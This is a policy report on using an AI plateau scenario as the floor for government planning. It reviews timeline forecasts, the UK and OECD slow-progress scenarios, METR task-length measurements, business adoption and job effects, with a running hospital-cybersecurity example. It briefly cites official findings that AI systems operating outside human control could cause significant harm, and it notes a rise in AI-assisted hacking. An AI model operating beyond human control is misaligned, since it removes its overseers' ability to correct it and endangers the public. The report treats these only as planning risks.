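# Using an AI plateau scenario as the minimum-impact baseline for policy planning

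## What a minimum-impact baseline is and why planners use one

A minimum-impact baseline is a planning assumption about the least impact from artificial intelligence (AI) that a government has to prepare for. To set it, planners imagine a plateau scenario, in which the most advanced AI systems either stop improving (a freeze) or improve much more slowly than before (a slowdown). They then work out how those systems would still affect jobs, security and public services.

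The people who need such an assumption are mostly people with budgets to set. Take a health ministry official who has to fix four years of spending on hospital cybersecurity. One adviser expects AI to outdo the best human experts at almost everything before the ministry has spent half the money. Another expects nothing of the kind for twenty years or more. The official cannot wait for them to agree and cannot pay for both plans. A minimum-impact baseline offers a place to start, in four steps:

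1. Assume a plateau. AI systems in 2030 are about as good at finding flaws in software as they are now, or only a little better.
2. Estimate what would follow anyway. Existing technology goes on spreading through firms, households and the state, which economists call diffusion, and criminals take it up too. Attacks on hospitals could therefore keep growing after the technology has stalled.
3. Take that estimate as the floor. The plan will not assume any smaller effect.
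4. Derive the least response, meaning the measures that would justify their cost even in this future.

Parts of the method appear in government scenario sets, forecasting studies and writing on decisions under uncertainty, but no single founding text sets it out. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes an early slow scenario by the economist Anton Korinek, who presented a "business as usual" future alongside two others in which human-level AI arrives in about twenty years and in about five. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, acknowledges that a long stagnation is possible and would considerably change the strategic picture, but does not develop that scenario.

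### How far apart the experts are

Estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, usually called AI timelines, now range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also think that, if nobody deliberately slows development by much, 2027 will likely bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of such a system before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress at about twice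 the historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100.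 Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 2047. These years all leave out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century, and including it would make the experts' median somewhat later than 2050.

Different definitions explain little of this gap. The panel considered AI that beats strong professionals, which is in that respect an easier target than AI that beats top experts, yet its date was more than twenty years later. Some of the gap may be due to news that came out after the panel answered, about half a year before Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast. Other groups fall in between. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according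 to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

In older surveys, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. But when respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The format of the task question also mattered. The 50% date was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

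These figures are now dated, and slow forecasts in general have fared poorly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

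### Deep uncertainty, and why a scenario is not a forecast

An insurer who covers ten thousand cars can predict fairly well how many will crash, though not which ones. This is risk, where the possible outcomes are familiar and their odds can be estimated from past experience. Under deep uncertainty, informed people disagree about the odds and sometimes about which outcomes are possible. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which sets out five futures for policymakers, describes deep uncertainty as a state where "outcomes and even the range of possibilities are unknown", and which more data or calculation cannot resolve.

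AI timelines fit that description rather well. Forecasters normally begin from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases, but Convergence Analysis points out that many of the important questions about AI have no similar past cases. The group also cites a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts did not converge on the risks from AI, even though they debated for months and had an incentive to persuade each other. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of expert and found that all of them had brought their dates forward in recent years and that none of their forecasts seemed especially reliable.

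Planning for the midpoint between short and long AI timelines could serve a planner badly in either case. The midpoint between 2027 and 2050 falls in the late 2030s, and a hospital budget drawn up for that date would be far too late if the short timelines are right and perhaps wasteful if the long ones are. The average also hides what the planner most needs to know, that the two camps expect different worlds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which argues that the large AI conference of that name should broker agreement, acknowledges "immense disagreement" among experts even about AI as it stands. It notes that some expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others see an important but normal technology.

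A forecast says what will probably happen, with a date or probability attached, and can be scored afterwards. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to test a plan against, and it can be useful without being likely. Sarma and colleagues draw a comparison with defence planners, who may argue over the probability of a crisis in Taiwan but do not wait for agreement before preparing options. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely its five scenarios are.

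In practice, scenarios and forecasts get mixed up. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it was both a scenario and a forecast. Many readers assumed the title gave the date the authors expected. In November 2025 the authors clarified in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their median estimates, the dates by which they gave even odds of arrival, were somewhat later.

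A planner can use a plateau scenario as a baseline without believing that AI will plateau, and would need a strong reason to believe it after the record that Todd describes. The baseline is attractive because people with very different forecasts can accept it. Someone who expects an explosion of capability in 2027 and someone who expects a normal technology can agree that hospitals will face *at least* the hacking tools that already exist, so a measure that depends only on this doesn't have to wait until they resolve their other disagreements. There is some sign that such limited agreement is possible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035, yet nearly all of them thought that governments were failing to keep pace.

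Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on comfortable futures, which seems to argue against using a minimum-impact baseline. They observe that preparing for hard scenarios often produces tools that also work in easy ones. The reverse isn't guaranteed, since a hospital network ready for today's attackers may be helpless against much better ones. Their warning is a good reason to plan beyond the baseline but a weaker reason to skip working it out, because a ministry that hasn't yet funded the measures it would need even if AI stalled is unlikely to be ready for anything worse.

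### Three claims that need three arguments

People who reason from an AI plateau scenario often go from "AI will be at least this capable" to "AI will have at least this much impact" to "we must do at least this much in response", as if each claim followed from the one before. A planner can be right about one and wrong about the next.

The capability floor is the lowest level of AI ability that the plan assumes for a given date. The hospital official might assume that in 2030 attackers can use systems as good at finding software flaws as today's best. The evidence for the floor comes from tests of existing systems and some reason to think that people will still have access to them.

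The impact floor is the smallest effect on a stated outcome that the plan assumes for a given date, such as the number of serious attacks on hospitals in 2030. No capability test can establish it, because the effect also depends on who adopts the technology, how fast, and what everyone else does in the meantime. For example, two of the five UK scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same low capability score. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most harms and job losses stay within certain sectors, while in Open Frontier the defences struggle and job losses are considerable. According to Todd, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance over the last eighteen months, but were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A planner who had inferred the economic impact from capability alone would have overestimated it.

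The minimum response is the set of measures that would be justified even if the plateau scenario came true. Planners have to argue that each measure works, that it costs less than the harm it prevents, and that hospitals would not do the same thing unprompted. Some harms are certain but still call for no new spending, because existing programmes deal with them or because nothing affordable would help. The impact floor has to describe what would happen *without* the response. If the official predicts few attacks because hospitals will have strengthened their systems, and then cites the low number as grounds for not paying to strengthen them, the reasoning is circular. The Government Office for Science avoids this by leaving any action by the UK government out of its scenarios, so that departments can test policies against them.

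### Two senses of "baseline"

The word "baseline" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In the foreword to the UK scenarios, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will use them as a "shared baseline for cross-government thinking". She means the whole set, from Slow Burn to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This kind of baseline is a common starting point, so the transport and health departments, for example, can test their plans against the same five futures and compare the results. A minimum-impact baseline is a level to measure up from, taken only from the slow end of the range. A department that confused the two could believe it was following central guidance while ignoring most of the futures in it.

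Still, the Government Office for Science does use a minimum-impact baseline in places. Three of its key findings apply even if AI disappoints. First, it expects that developers could get more out of AI systems even with a significant slowdown, by finding new ways to integrate them and build them into products. Second, it warns that "even without dramatic capability improvements", significant harm could come from AI-enabled cyberattacks, scientific capabilities that could be used for weapons as well as medicine, systems operating outside human control, and people's dependence on AI. Third, it thinks the nature of work is likely to change as routine tasks become automated, even in futures with less capable AI or lower unemployment.

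The remark about integration concerns capability, and the other two concern impact. None of them identifies a measure that would be worth taking in all five futures, so departments are left to work out a minimum response themselves. Harm that could occur is worth investigating, but a minimum-impact baseline requires the stronger claim that at least a certain amount of harm will occur, or is probable enough to budget for. Of the three, only the finding about work comes close to that.

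These findings also don't assume that progress stops. The office scores capability in 2030 from 1 to 5, and explains that the ends of the scale are not absolute limits. Even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. Progress therefore slows but continues in the slowest official scenario, and a planner who wants a minimum-impact baseline first has to decide how much further progress, if any, to assume.

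## Defining the plateau

A planner who assumes that AI will plateau still has to decide whether progress stops or only slows, when this happens, which abilities stop improving, and what causes it. Published slow-progress scenarios differ on all four points. Some also describe systems weaker than those already in use, which makes them unsuitable as a minimum-impact baseline.

### Freeze or slowdown

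METR's time horizon, or task length, is a common measure of AI progress. METR gives AI systems software tasks, finds out how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

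*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), uses this measure to describe both kinds of plateau. In the freeze scenario, called Progress Stalls, task length reaches double its 2025 level and stays there. In the slowdown scenario, called Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so if one doubling takes seven months, the next three take about nine, twelve and fifteen.

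A freeze and a slowdown soon lead to very different systems. Four years from December 2026, task length would be:

- the same as now in a freeze;
- about 11 times as long if the doubling time rose to fourteen months and stayed there;
- about 19 times as long if each doubling took 30% longer than the last, starting from seven months;
- about 116 times as long if the seven-month trend continued.

Even at half the old pace, AI systems would go from handling a day and a half of work to handling more than three weeks of it.

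A freeze makes a better floor than a slowdown because the planner doesn't have to guess how fast AI will improve. It is also less likely. Hobbs and colleagues think developers will probably find some better algorithms before 2030, and even disappointing returns from larger models would bring some improvement. A planner can use a freeze as the floor and a slowdown as the next case to test.

### When the plateau begins

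The later a plateau begins, the more capable its AI systems are. In Progress Stalls, the plateau begins soon after 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI* in July 2025, and in its Plateau scenario progress levels off by late 2026. In the Government Office for Science's two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give no start date in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to make forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, each of which describes only what AI can do at the end of 2030.

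| Scenario | When progress stops or slows | What the best systems can do | Age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls (Hobbs and colleagues) | Stops soon after 2025 | Short, clearly scoped tasks with a lot of human help; about 4 hours of software work; some university-level mathematics | Up to October 2025; some ability scores date from late 2024 |
| Slow Burn and Open Frontier (Government Office for Science) | Slows after 2028 | Better than experts at software and cybersecurity, including tasks that take a person days; as good as a competent assistant at well-scoped work; weak at open-ended tasks | Published June 2026; cites task lengths from February 2026 |
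| Plateau (Centre for Future Generations) | Levels off by late 2026 | Useful specialised agents for coding and accounting; general agents that lose track of long tasks; mistakes in basic physics | Published July 2025 |
| Slow progress (Karger and colleagues) | No date given | About half of freelance software jobs that take a person 8 hours; assistant's tasks of up to an hour; literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Scenarios in use by June 2025; survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 |

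The UK minimum assumes much more capable AI than Progress Stalls does, since it lies well above the AI of mid-2026 and Progress Stalls leaves AI roughly where it was in 2025. If one department plans for "the slow scenario" using the UK set and another uses the OECD paper, they will prepare for different technologies.

The UK's slowdown date and AI abilities are also hard to reconcile. The Government Office for Science reports that task length had reached about 12 hours by February 2026. On the seven-month doubling trend, it would pass 100 hours, or nearly three working weeks, by the start of 2028, before the slowdown begins. Yet the office's slow trajectory has AI completing tasks that take an expert "days" in 2030. The office warns that METR's figures are only one of its sources and come from structured tasks with checkable answers. Still, a planner who borrows either the date or the abilities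 should derive the other from it instead of copying both.

It also matters whether the date refers to research or to products. Whitfill and colleagues point out that developers need time to turn new chips and algorithms into a finished model. If research stalled today, products could therefore keep improving for some months.

### Which abilities stay fixed

AI can be excellent at one kind of work and poor at another, so the baseline has to be set separately for each ability. Hobbs and colleagues rate nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the scores for 2030 are the same as those for late 2024. Language, creativity, vision and knowledge score 3. Problem solving, social interaction, self-monitoring, handling objects and robotic intelligence score 2.

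They also estimate task lengths, by doubling the longest tasks that AI could complete half the time in 2025. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 can manage:

- PhD-level science questions that take an expert about a day;
- software tasks of four hours;
- mathematics problems of three hours;
- three hours of driving before a human has to intervene;
- three or four minutes of using a computer, navigating websites or controlling a simulated robot arm.

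The software figure starts from 137 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. One passage in the paper has 217 minutes, but 137 matches the paper's table and the 2 hours 17 minutes that Karger and colleagues give.

Progress Stalls has two variants, in each of which one ability improves while the rest stay the same. In AI as a Narrow Tool, developers train systems on problems with checkable answers. The systems get better at coding, mathematics and similar work, and their problem-solving score rises to 3, but they cannot combine tasks to reach a larger goal. In Simple AI Agents, the self-monitoring score rises to 3 instead. These systems can do simple computer jobs for a user with acceptable reliability, but still struggle with unfamiliar problems. In an attack on a hospital, a narrow tool might find a flaw that a criminal then has to exploit, while an agent might carry out more of the attack itself.

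No published scenario has the lowest level of every ability. Karger and colleagues' slow scenario has household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. In Progress Stalls, robots can do only simple tasks in heavily controlled places, or more complex ones after a lot of special training. A planner who wants the lowest level of each ability would have to take the robotics assumptions from one scenario and the software assumptions from another, then check that the combination makes sense.

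Planners should also decide whether the cost of running models stays fixed. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, developers stop making better models but learn to compress the existing ones until they run on phones and laptops. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. If ability freezes while costs keep falling, many more people, including criminals, will be able to use AI of the same ability. Assuming that costs freeze too is a stronger assumption and needs separate justification.

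### What causes the plateau, and how long it lasts

The cause says a good deal about how long a plateau will last and how it might end.

Whitfill and colleagues have modelled a shortage of computing power, or compute. In their model, task length depends on the compute used to train a system, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. In the long run this leads to a simple relation:

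growth rate of task length = *c* × growth rate of compute

Here *c* is a constant estimated from past data. If compute grows half as fast, task length does too, and the seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. A shortage of compute therefore produces a slowdown. Even if developers stopped adding compute, under these equations they could keep finding better algorithms on their existing machines, but more and more slowly.

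As an illustration, the researchers used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. Task length rose with compute much as predicted, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the result decisive. They also assume that compute, not the number or skill of researchers, limits improvements in algorithms. That rules out AI systems doing the research and sharply accelerating progress without more chips. Lifland and colleagues' evidence that AI is already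 speeding up research at one developer casts some doubt on this assumption. If AI systems doing research can make up for missing chips, a compute shortage would slow progress less than the model predicts.

This kind of slowdown lasts as long as compute grows slowly, which planners can track through power supplies, chip production and spending. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that electricity would begin to limit the growth of training around 2030. An earlier compute shortage would probably have another cause, such as a loss of investment.

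Training data could also run short. The Government Office for Science notes that developers may use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030. Hobbs and colleagues think video, audio and machine-generated data will probably fill the gap. If these sources don't, the plateau would last until somebody found a way for models to learn more from less data, and nobody can predict when that would happen.

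A limit in the methods could last longest. Hobbs and colleagues compare their freeze to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. They found no decisive evidence that AI is close to such a barrier. A limit of this kind could hold for decades, or a new design could suddenly remove it. The Centre for Future Generations wrote two endings for Plateau to cover both possibilities. In one, a last, enormous training run brings only modest gains, and an "AI winter" follows. In the other, the run succeeds and rapid progress resumes in 2027, less than a year after it levelled off.

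A fall in investment would probably cause a shorter plateau. The cost of computing to train a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, according to Hobbs and colleagues, so developers depend on investors who expect a return. In Plateau, funding collapses in 2027 and confidence starts to return during 2028. In Slow Burn, the market falls in 2028 and has mostly recovered by 2030. The writers chose these dates to make a coherent story, and a real slump could last much longer. Its effects would also be delayed, because developers would still finish and use the data centres they had already paid for.

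Conflict could cut off the supply of chips, which is the cause of the slowdown in Open Frontier. The supply is vulnerable because one company, Nvidia, has 92% of the market for the graphics processors that AI runs on, according to the Government Office for Science. The shortage would last until the conflict ended and factories and trade were rebuilt. It would also affect countries unevenly. A country that lost access to new chips could plateau while its adversaries did not, and its hospitals would have to defend themselves against attackers whose tools were still improving.

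Finally, governments or companies could slow AI down on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues mention this possibility, but none of the four scenario sets makes it the main cause. Such a slowdown would last only as long as the political will behind it, and developers might catch up quickly afterwards, using the chips and ideas they had accumulated during it. A government should leave its own slowdown out of a baseline, just as it leaves out its other policy responses.

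A planner who uses the plateau only as a capability floor doesn't need to specify its cause, because if the plateau ends early, AI will be more capable than the floor, which will still be a valid lower bound. The cause matters when a plan relies on the plateau lasting, for example by delaying a measure that takes five years to set up.

### The scenarios against the AI of late 2026

By December 2026, AI had already passed several of these floors.

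The clearest case is software, where Progress Stalls allows for tasks of about four hours in 2030. By the Government Office for Science's figures, task length was already three times that in February 2026, when the OECD paper came out. A change in the test doesn't explain the gap, because when METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new results mostly fell within the margins of error of the old ones.

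The 12-hour figure is ten months old. If task length has kept to the seven-month trend, it is now about 32 hours. If it has grown twice as fast, the pace that METR recently estimated for Anthropic, it is close to 90 hours. That would exceed even the *slowdown* figure for mid-2030, which is two days, or 48 hours of work, since Hobbs and colleagues count days round the clock.

| Ability | Published floor for 2030 | Evidence from 2026 | Has AI passed it? |
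|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 hours, at 50% success (Hobbs and colleagues) | 12 hours in February | Yes |
| Software, at professional standard | Half of all 8-hour freelance jobs (Karger and colleagues) | 12 hours in February, but at 50% success | Unclear |
| Mathematics | Some university-level problems; 3 hours (Hobbs and colleagues) | Hundreds of open research problems solved by October | Yes |
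| Using computers and websites | 3 to 4 minutes (Hobbs and colleagues) | Agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with little help | Almost certainly |
| Learning after release | Largely absent (Hobbs and colleagues) | Still no natural way to keep learning from experience, as of June | No |
| Driving | 3 hours without intervention (Hobbs and colleagues) | Needs a new measurement; the old trend points to 2027 | Probably not |
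| Robots | Simple tasks in controlled places (Hobbs and colleagues) | Needs a new measurement | Unclear |

In mathematics, AI may have passed even the UK minimum. The Government Office for Science lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields in which AI outperforms experts on its slow trajectory. It adds mathematics only on the middle trajectory, where progress continues at its recent pace. On the slow trajectory, AI also remains poor at producing new insights. But three months after the office published its scenarios, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem that Todd mentions. AI may also have passed Karger and colleagues' slow scenario in mathematics, since in that scenario it rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so AI may not have passed these scenarios in chemistry or medicine.

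The slowdown in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario starts too early. The scenario correctly predicted that coding agents would become routine, but it also predicted that funding would dry up and progress would level off by late 2026. Outside funding for AI companies instead grew by more than 200% in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and the evidence behind Lifland and colleagues' new forecasts points to faster progress. A planner could still use the scenario's description of a plateau, but would need to set a later start date and raise the AI abilities it assumes to match.

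The comparison is less certain where reliability matters. A system that fails half the time is of little use for running a payroll, though it may be good enough for a criminal who can retry without risk. GPT-5 could complete 26-minute tasks at an 80% success rate, so a freeze at double that level would set the floor at 52 minutes. METR's estimate for the best system of February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 63 minutes, which is above the floor by a margin small enough to be measurement error.

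The 50% figures may also be too high. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a task length of 14 and a half hours, compared with the 12 hours that the Government Office for Science later reported for that month. Participants in the discussion of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* note that the 50% and 80% measures used to rise together but have recently diverged, which could mean that noise has inflated the 50% figures. Only a very large error would bring 12 hours down to four, but a planner should not treat 12 as exact.

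Karger and colleagues count an ability as achieved only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and its computing bill is no higher than the professional's 2025 salary for the same time. METR's task lengths do not show whether a system meets either condition. AI might therefore be well past the four-hour floor in Progress Stalls and still fall short of this standard on ordinary freelance jobs, which tend to be messier than test problems.

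### Why a floor below the present is an error

On a plateau, AI stays as good as it is now. People in 2030 would have *worse* AI than in 2026 only if they lost access to what they have now, for example because a developer withdrew its models, prices rose beyond what most users can pay, or a war cut a country off from foreign data centres. These events are possible, but they are not part of a plateau, and a planner who expects one has to argue for it.

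Some AI abilities would be very hard to take away, because developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them and nobody can recall the copies. The Government Office for Science estimates that an open-weight model matches the best closed model after about three months. Criminals will therefore keep roughly today's tools even if every AI company shuts down. A hospital that rents its AI from a foreign supplier could lose access, so the minimum capability available to attackers may be higher than the minimum defenders can count on.

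When the concern is harm, a low floor makes a plan less cautious. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so task length is some guide to what attackers can do. If the hospital official from the first section used the four-hour figure from Progress Stalls, the plan would prepare hospitals for weaker attackers than those they already face. The official might also drop measures that today's AI already justifies, because they would seem to depend on future progress.

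The official should instead start from the latest measurement of each relevant ability and write its date beside it. The definition for the hospital plan could then read: "From December 2026 to the end of 2030, the best AI systems get no better at finding and exploiting software flaws, but they get cheaper to run. Criminals have open-weight models that start about three months behind the best systems and catch up by spring 2027."

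## Estimating what AI would still change if progress stalled

The hospital official has now settled on an assumption about what attackers' tools can do until the end of 2030. The impact floor also has to allow for more criminals using those tools, and for more firms using AI of the same quality to answer phones or check invoices. Planners have to estimate this growth by combining surveys, employment data and economists' forecasts.

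### Why impacts grow when capability doesn't

A planner can split the impact of AI into three parts:

impact = number of users × uses per user × effect of each use

A freeze limits only the effect of each use, and even that can rise as people find better ways to use the same system.

The number of people using generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, is still far from its maximum. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years.

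Outside rules and internal reorganisation also delay AI's effects. AI Frontiers notes that AI already reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to deal with medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and licensing boards. If those obstacles are removed in 2029, the effect will come that year, from AI that existed in 2026. Firms also have to retrain staff and redesign how they work before they see much benefit from AI. National accounts mostly don't count that effort as investment, so productivity can look flat for years and then pick up.

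Applications can also keep improving long after a language model has stopped, because developers can go on writing software around it. Eloundou and colleagues (2024), whose measure Karger and colleagues use to compare occupations, looked for tasks that a language model could help a worker finish in half the time. For some tasks, the model was enough on its own. Others would first need more software, such as a program that feeds the model a company's records.

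Open-weight models would keep AI's impact from falling back, because nobody can recall them once they are released. In autumn 2026, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had noticed "a marked rise" since September in attacks combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attackers used existing methods, but carried them out faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

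For the hospital official, this is good evidence that harm can grow because more people use existing models. It isn't a clean test of a plateau, though, because open models also improved during 2026. A rise over two or three months is also weak evidence about the next four years.

Some effects of AI would shrink if progress stalled. Goldman Sachs economists cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general construction trend since 2022. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. If a stall deterred investors, much of this work could disappear while offices kept adopting AI. Planners should estimate the two effects separately, because a combined estimate could show no change even if AI use rose sharply and building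 fell sharply.

### How far adoption has got

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%, so the older and newer figures don't form a single trend.

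Lichtenberg reports that the broader measure has since reached 25.0% of establishments and that 28.2% expect to use AI within six months. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted half a year ago. It is very uneven across industries and firm sizes. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the same survey by firm size. In October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

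Surveys of company leaders give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The samples and questions differ, so the gap between 25% and 69% isn't evidence of growth. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

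Among American workers, the answer depends on what counts as use:

- 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, which Kemp describes in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).
- 45% of workers use it at least monthly, as Lazer, Uslu and colleagues found in *AI and Time at Work* (2026).
- 28% of employees use it at least weekly, in a study by Gallup and two partners that Chalfant cites in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026).
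- 16% of employees use it every day, again according to Gallup's third-quarter survey.

Existing AI could still spread to new users and be used more by people who already use it a little. In a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 adults by Lazer and colleagues, a third of workers said they use AI at least monthly and save an hour or more a week with it. Only 9% reported saving eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If some of the lighter users learned to work as the heaviest users do, the total could rise considerably without any better AI. Not everyone would save more time, because a roofer has less use for a language model than an accountant does. The figures are also workers' own estimates of the time they save.

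To set a floor for adoption, a planner might start from the Census measure, which rose roughly seven points in a year. At that rate, about 53% of US establishments would use AI by the end of 2030. But AI was improving during that year, and some firms may have adopted it for that reason, which would no longer apply on a plateau. Halving the rate to allow for this gives about 39%. The planner should state that the halving is a judgement rather than a measurement.

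### What has happened to jobs so far

AI adoption has grown without many visible job losses so far. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

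Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed likewise reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Yet the surveyed executives expect, on average, that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Neither group had to assume that AI would stop improving, so a planner can't apply these forecasts directly to a plateau scenario.

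AI may already have reduced employment among young workers, but the evidence reviewed by Karger and colleagues conflicts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted generative AI, which suggests that something else may have caused the decline. An education ministry that wants a minimum estimate of lost entry-level jobs has reason to investigate, but no reliable figure exists yet.

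Goldman Sachs's figures offer a starting point for estimating job losses across the US economy. Lichtenberg reports that the bank's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses firms that quietly stop hiring. The bank's own model, which tries to capture the net effect, estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. If that rate held from December 2026 to the end of 2030, the total would be about 530,000 jobs.

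This crude estimate could be too high or too low. The rate could rise as firms finish reorganising, or fall once they have made the easiest cuts. There are signs of a lull. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A cautious planner would set the floor below 530,000 and treat 530,000 as the outcome if the rate doesn't change.

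### What economists expect under slow progress

The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closer to what a planner needs, because it ties economic forecasts to a stated level of AI. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Each gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. They also judged six policies.

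The researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay the use of the abilities described in each scenario. Of the three scenarios, the slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant, is closest to a plateau.

The average probabilities were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
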